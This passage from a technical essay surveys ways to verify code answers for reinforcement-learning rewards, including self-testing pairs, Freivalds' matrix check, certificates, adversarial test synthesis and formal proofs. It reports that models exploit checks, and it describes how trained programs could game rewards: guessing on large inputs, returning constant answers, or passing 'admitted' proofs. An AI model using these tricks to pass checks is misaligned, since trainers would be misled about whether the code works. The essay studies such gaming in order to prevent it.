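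The benchmark results show that current models write exploits even when nobody has trained them on the check being exploited, although earlier training on similar rewards may have taught them to. The training results show that a reward can make a known exploit more common and that a targeted filter can make it rare again. Together, these results suggest that more capable models are better able to exploit a check, but that how often a model does so depends heavily on whether training rewards it.

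## Ways to check answers on large inputs

A program that searches exhaustively on small inputs and guesses on large ones passes every comparison with a slow reference. To catch it, a tester has to judge its answers to large inputs without knowing the correct ones, which is easy for some tasks.

### Comparing a program's answers with each other

In the coin task, taking one coin away from an optimal payment leaves an optimal payment of the remaining amount. This links the answers for different amounts. If f(a) is a correct program's answer for amount a, then

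f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1 + the smallest f(a − c)

where c can be any coin worth at most a.

With coins of 1, 1,000 and 1,001, the greedy program returns 1,000 coins for the amount 2,000. Removing one coin leaves 1,999, 1,000 or 999, for which the program returns 999, 1 and 999. The smallest of these is 1, so the answer for 2,000 should be 2, which is that 1 plus the removed coin. These four runs show that at least one of the program's answers is wrong, and the reference never has to run.

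If the rule holds at every amount from zero up to some limit, all the answers up to that limit are correct. The proof is by induction. The answer for zero is correct. Suppose the answers for all amounts below a are correct. An optimal payment of a consists of some coin c and an optimal payment of a − c, so the right answer for a is 1 plus the smallest f(a − c), which is the value the rule requires for f(a).

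But a tester who can check every amount doesn't need the candidate's answers. The tester can use the rule to compute the right answers from zero upwards, with three comparisons per amount for these coins, which gives a much faster reference. This doesn't work for every task. For example, finding the shortest route through 40 towns this way would mean computing routes through about a trillion subsets of those towns.

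Spot checks take less compute but lose the guarantee. The greedy program breaks the rule only at 2,000, 3,001, 4,002 and every 1,001st amount after that. Above one million, nearly all its answers are wrong, but it breaks the rule at only 0.1% of amounts. At 1,000,500, for example, it answers 1,500, and its answers for the three smaller amounts are 1,499, 1,500 and 1,499. These four answers fit the rule even though all of them are wrong. Finding a violation with 95% probability takes about 3,000 random spot checks, or 12,000 runs of the candidate.

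### Programs that test and correct themselves

For some functions, a program that is wrong on many inputs will often give answers that contradict each other. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this in 1990 to test programs without a second program, which might make the same mistakes. Warmbrand (2003) explains the method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, using the example of a program that computes the remainder when x is divided by R.

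When numbers are divided by R, the remainder of a sum equals the sum of the remainders, minus R if that total is R or more. For example, dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 4 for 11 and 5 for 12, so the remainder for their sum, 23, is 4 + 5 − 7 = 2. The tester draws two large numbers at random, runs the program on both and on their sum, and checks that the three answers follow this rule. A program that always returns 0 would pass, so a second test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder, again subtracting R if necessary.

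Warmbrand gives figures for multiplying two numbers and taking the remainder. For 99% confidence, the two tests need about 21,000 runs of the program. A program that is wrong on at least one input in 16 then fails with a probability of at least 99%, and one that is wrong on at most one in 864 passes with the same probability. Between those rates, there is no guarantee.

The lecture notes *Linearity Testing* prove a similar result for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. If the addition test fails with probability p, the function differs from some function that always passes on at most a fraction 4.5p of the inputs, so a 1% failure rate means a difference of at most 4.5%. The greedy coin program, however, can break its rule at only 0.1% of amounts and still be wrong almost everywhere. The coin rule compares each amount with three fixed neighbours, whose answers may share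 its error, whereas the addition test compares each input with random partners from the whole range.

Each round needs three answers because some functions are far from passing the addition test everywhere, yet any two of their values are consistent with a function that does (Moshkovitz, 2016, *Linearity Testing*, lecture notes).

A tester can also use a program that is right on most inputs to correct its own errors. To find the remainder of x, the tester splits x into a random number and the rest, runs the program on both parts and adds the results. Each part is a random number even though x isn't, so if the program is wrong on a fifth of all inputs, the sum is wrong at most two fifths of the time. The most common result over many splits is therefore almost certainly right. For multiplication with a remainder, about 220 runs give 99% confidence in the corrected answer if the program is wrong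 on at most one input in 16. The tester can then compare the corrected answer with the program's direct output on x, however large x is.

The method also works for ordinary multiplication, modular exponentiation, and multiplying polynomials or matrices. Most competition problems lack the structure it needs. The guarantee also assumes that the program's answer depends only on its input. A program that remembers earlier runs could make its answers consistent with each other, so a trainer would have to start each run afresh.

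### Metamorphic relations

For almost any task, there are weaker relations between the answers to different inputs. Testing with them has been called metamorphic testing since a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin x, which can be checked without knowing the right value. Shuffling a list shouldn't change the sorted result. Doubling the length of every road should double the length of the shortest route, and adding a road should never make that route longer.

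Such tests need only a few extra runs. If an exact relation fails on valid inputs, at least one answer is wrong. But a pass may be very weak evidence that the answers are right, since a program that always returns 0 satisfies both relations about roads.

Relations also differ greatly in how often they expose the same error. In the coin task, paying a + b should never take more coins than paying a and b separately. The greedy program breaks this relation only if a and b both leave a remainder of 1,000 when divided by 1,001, for example when both are 1,000. That happens for about one random pair in a million, a thousand times less often than a random amount breaks the first rule.

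Rewarding a model only for satisfying such relations might teach it to write programs that return the same answer for every input. Checking against the reference prevents this on small inputs, but a program could still switch to a constant answer on large ones. The most useful relations therefore connect large inputs to small ones whose answers have been checked against the reference.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

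A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. The tester draws a list r of n random 0s and 1s, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times, so it takes 3n² multiplications.

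If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists reveal it. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The ith number in Dr is that entry times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. With the rest of r fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this number, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^k.

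For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), the correct and incorrect matrices both give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the correct matrix gives (22, 50) and the program's matrix gives (22, 51), so the test catches it.

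For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take six billion, and the chance that they all miss a wrong product is below one in a million. Choosing the numbers in r from a wider range reduces the number of rounds needed. If each number is drawn at random from 0 to 999, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma implies that a round misses an error with probability at most 1/1,000, so two rounds bring the chance down to at most one in a million.

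This guarantee holds even if training has optimised the program to pass the check, as long as the tester draws r after the program returns its answer. A program with access to r beforehand could return a wrong matrix that passes. The guarantee covers only the matrices tested, so the choice of inputs matters as much as before.

Rounding errors complicate the comparison. One solution is to do the check in exact arithmetic and fill A and B with whole numbers small enough that every sum stays below 16,777,216. Single precision represents every whole number up to that limit exactly. This method reveals a wrong algorithm but doesn't measure the program's rounding error on fractions.

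### Answers that come with a proof

A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. Suppose a program finds that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12. If it also returns the numbers −2 and 3, a checker can confirm that 12 divides both inputs and that −2 · 84 + 3 · 60 = 12. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 divides the left-hand side, so it also divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12.

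Many standard tasks have certificates. For example, a program may have to decide whether the nodes of a graph can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. The certificate is the two groups if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of edges, which makes such a split impossible, if the answer is no. Either can be checked in a single pass, even in a graph with millions of edges. To prove that a target is missing from a sorted array, a program can give two neighbouring items, one smaller than the target and one larger.

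For optimisation tasks, a certificate has to show both that a solution exists and that no better one does. In the coin task, this is easy for some amounts. For 1,000,500, a program can return 500 coins of 1,000 and 500 of 1,001. Since 999 coins are worth at most 999,999, this amount needs at least 1,000 coins. For 1,999, the same argument shows only that one coin is too few, while the right answer is 999. For harder tasks, such as finding the shortest route through many towns, no known certificate is always short.

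If the checker is correct, a wrong answer with a certificate can never pass, regardless of how large the input is or where the program came from. This makes certificates especially useful against programs that guess on large inputs. But someone has to design the certificate, and the model has to write a more complicated program. A correct answer with a faulty certificate counts as a failure, so recall may drop.

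### Agreement among fast programs

If there is no fast way to check an answer, a tester can run several fast programs on the same large input and compare their results. This works for almost any task and takes one extra run per program. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct, since separately written programs often share errors, but the tester can choose programs that differ in ways that matter for large inputs. For example, if the candidate is in C++, a second program in Python can't have the same integer overflow, because Python's integers have no fixed limit.

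Comparing answers among the programs GRPO has already sampled would take the least compute, but rewarding agreement among them is risky. Suppose five of eight programs use a greedy algorithm that gives the same wrong answer, and the other three are correct. If a program scores 1 for matching the majority's answer and 0 otherwise, the greedy programs get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones get −1.29, so training makes the greedy error more common.

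### Finding inputs that break wrong programs

Even a perfect checker catches only the faults that the test inputs expose. He et al. prompted a model to predict likely mistakes and write inputs that would expose them. Two methods from 2026 use actual wrong programs instead.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a method that starts by having a model write many faulty programs for each problem. It keeps the programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and if several fail exactly the same tests, it keeps only one of them. The model then uses these programs to write new tests that break them. A validator removes invalid inputs, a reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the method keeps a test only if at least one faulty program fails it. Finally, it groups tests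 that break similar sets of programs and selects some from each group, which leaves about 200 tests per problem.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, which already had around 100 tests per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, and from the competition site Codeforces.

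| Tests and reward used in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ tests | 65.4 | 35.6 |
| Tests made with He and colleagues' method | 65.3 | 35.7 |
| RobustTests, all-or-nothing reward | 67.8 | 38.5 |
| RobustTests, partial credit | 68.4 | 38.5 |

Most of the three-point gain on LiveCodeBench comes from the tests. Writing new tests without the final selection raised the score to 66.8%, and selecting a more varied set of the original tests raised it to 66.9%, so variety seems to matter about as much as new inputs.

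The partial credit is meant to limit the damage from faulty tests. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. If one of 200 tests is wrong, a correct program gets only 0.0995, but GRPO can make up for this. If a group contains two correct programs and six that pass half the tests and receive 0.05, the correct ones still get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had passed every test.

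In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests. At first, the model earned a reward for any test whose expected output matched that of a known correct solution, unless it had copied the test from the problem statement. Later, the test also had to make one of the model's own recent wrong programs fail. Starting with this stricter requirement didn't work for a small model because it almost never produced such a test and so had nothing to learn from.

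Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.6% of LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt before training and 37.0% afterwards. A version that learned by imitating a larger model's programs and tests reached 32.1%. Programs were still scored only on the dataset's own tests, so the new tests didn't make the reward for programs stricter. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to what the model learns about errors by writing tests. The gain also includes the effect of ordinary training on programs, although they report that the combined training did better than training on programs alone.

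A more direct measure of the tests is how well they pick the best of 32 programs. Before training, choosing the program that passed the most of the model's own tests scored 43.0%, about the same as choosing with a separate reward model (42.7%). After training, choosing with the model's tests scored 48.8%, and choosing with the reward model scored 43.0%.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound for this kind of selection. If at least one of N programs is correct, the probability of choosing a wrong one is at most

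(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

where K is the number of independent tests, α is the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ is the share of tests that correctly expose a wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. The bound requires δ to be greater than α. With 32 programs and a gap of 0.5 between δ and α, the bound is 57% for 32 tests but only about 0.01% for 100. If one of the programs fails only on inputs larger than any the model writes, δ is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

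Both methods look for tests that break programs the existing tests already reject. They don't target wrong programs that pass all the existing tests, which are the ones new tests would be most valuable for catching. The new tests may still catch some of these by accident. Both methods also need a correct solution that can run on the new inputs, so a slow reference would limit them to small inputs.

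### Proof for inputs of every size

A formal proof can show that a candidate and its reference agree on all inputs. The proof consists of small logical steps, which a program such as Lean or Rocq checks one by one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model tries again.

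A reward based on such proofs would almost never pass a program that violates its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. It would fail many correct programs if the model could write them but not prove them correct. Like a small-case check, it would need a speed test.

Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The project took existing tests that feed random data to the libraries and turned each into a statement about every possible input under 64 megabytes. Claude then proved that the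 compiled program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

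These proofs cover far more inputs than any test could, but they have a size limit. For example, the array of 67 million items that crashed TimSort wouldn't fit into an input under 64 megabytes, even at one byte per item. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory.

Most of them show that a program doesn't crash, which is much weaker than showing that its answers are right. Two other results from the project come closer to proving equivalence with a reference. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter.

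The description could be wrong, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known special cases. The proof covers the step from the description to the new interpreter, while differential testing checks the description against the real CPython.

Proofs can also leave out code that the program depends on. A different version of zlib, written in Lean, has a proof that decompressing any compressed data of less than one gigabyte returns the original. The blog kirancodes.me reports that an AI agent ran this program more than 105 million times on random and altered inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program uses. *Lean proved this program was correct;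 then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, notes that this bug and the other one the agent found were both outside what the proofs covered.

The theorem about decompression also shows how a specification can be too weak. Two programs that return their input unchanged satisfy it, though they compress nothing. If a reward depended on this theorem alone, a model could earn it by writing those two programs.

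A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reported an error in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. According to this account, the specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. The proof that the program matched the specification was marked "admitted", which tells the proof tool to accept it without checking, so the tool did not detect the mismatch. A trainer who rewards proofs would have to forbid this option, because a model could use it to earn the reward for any program.

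Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They also note that a formal model can serve as an executable reference for tests. The slow reference for a programming task can be both the specification and the test reference, since it is short, simple and easy to run on examples. A proof that the fast program is equivalent to it would then show that the two agree on inputs of any size, including any where the reference is wrong.
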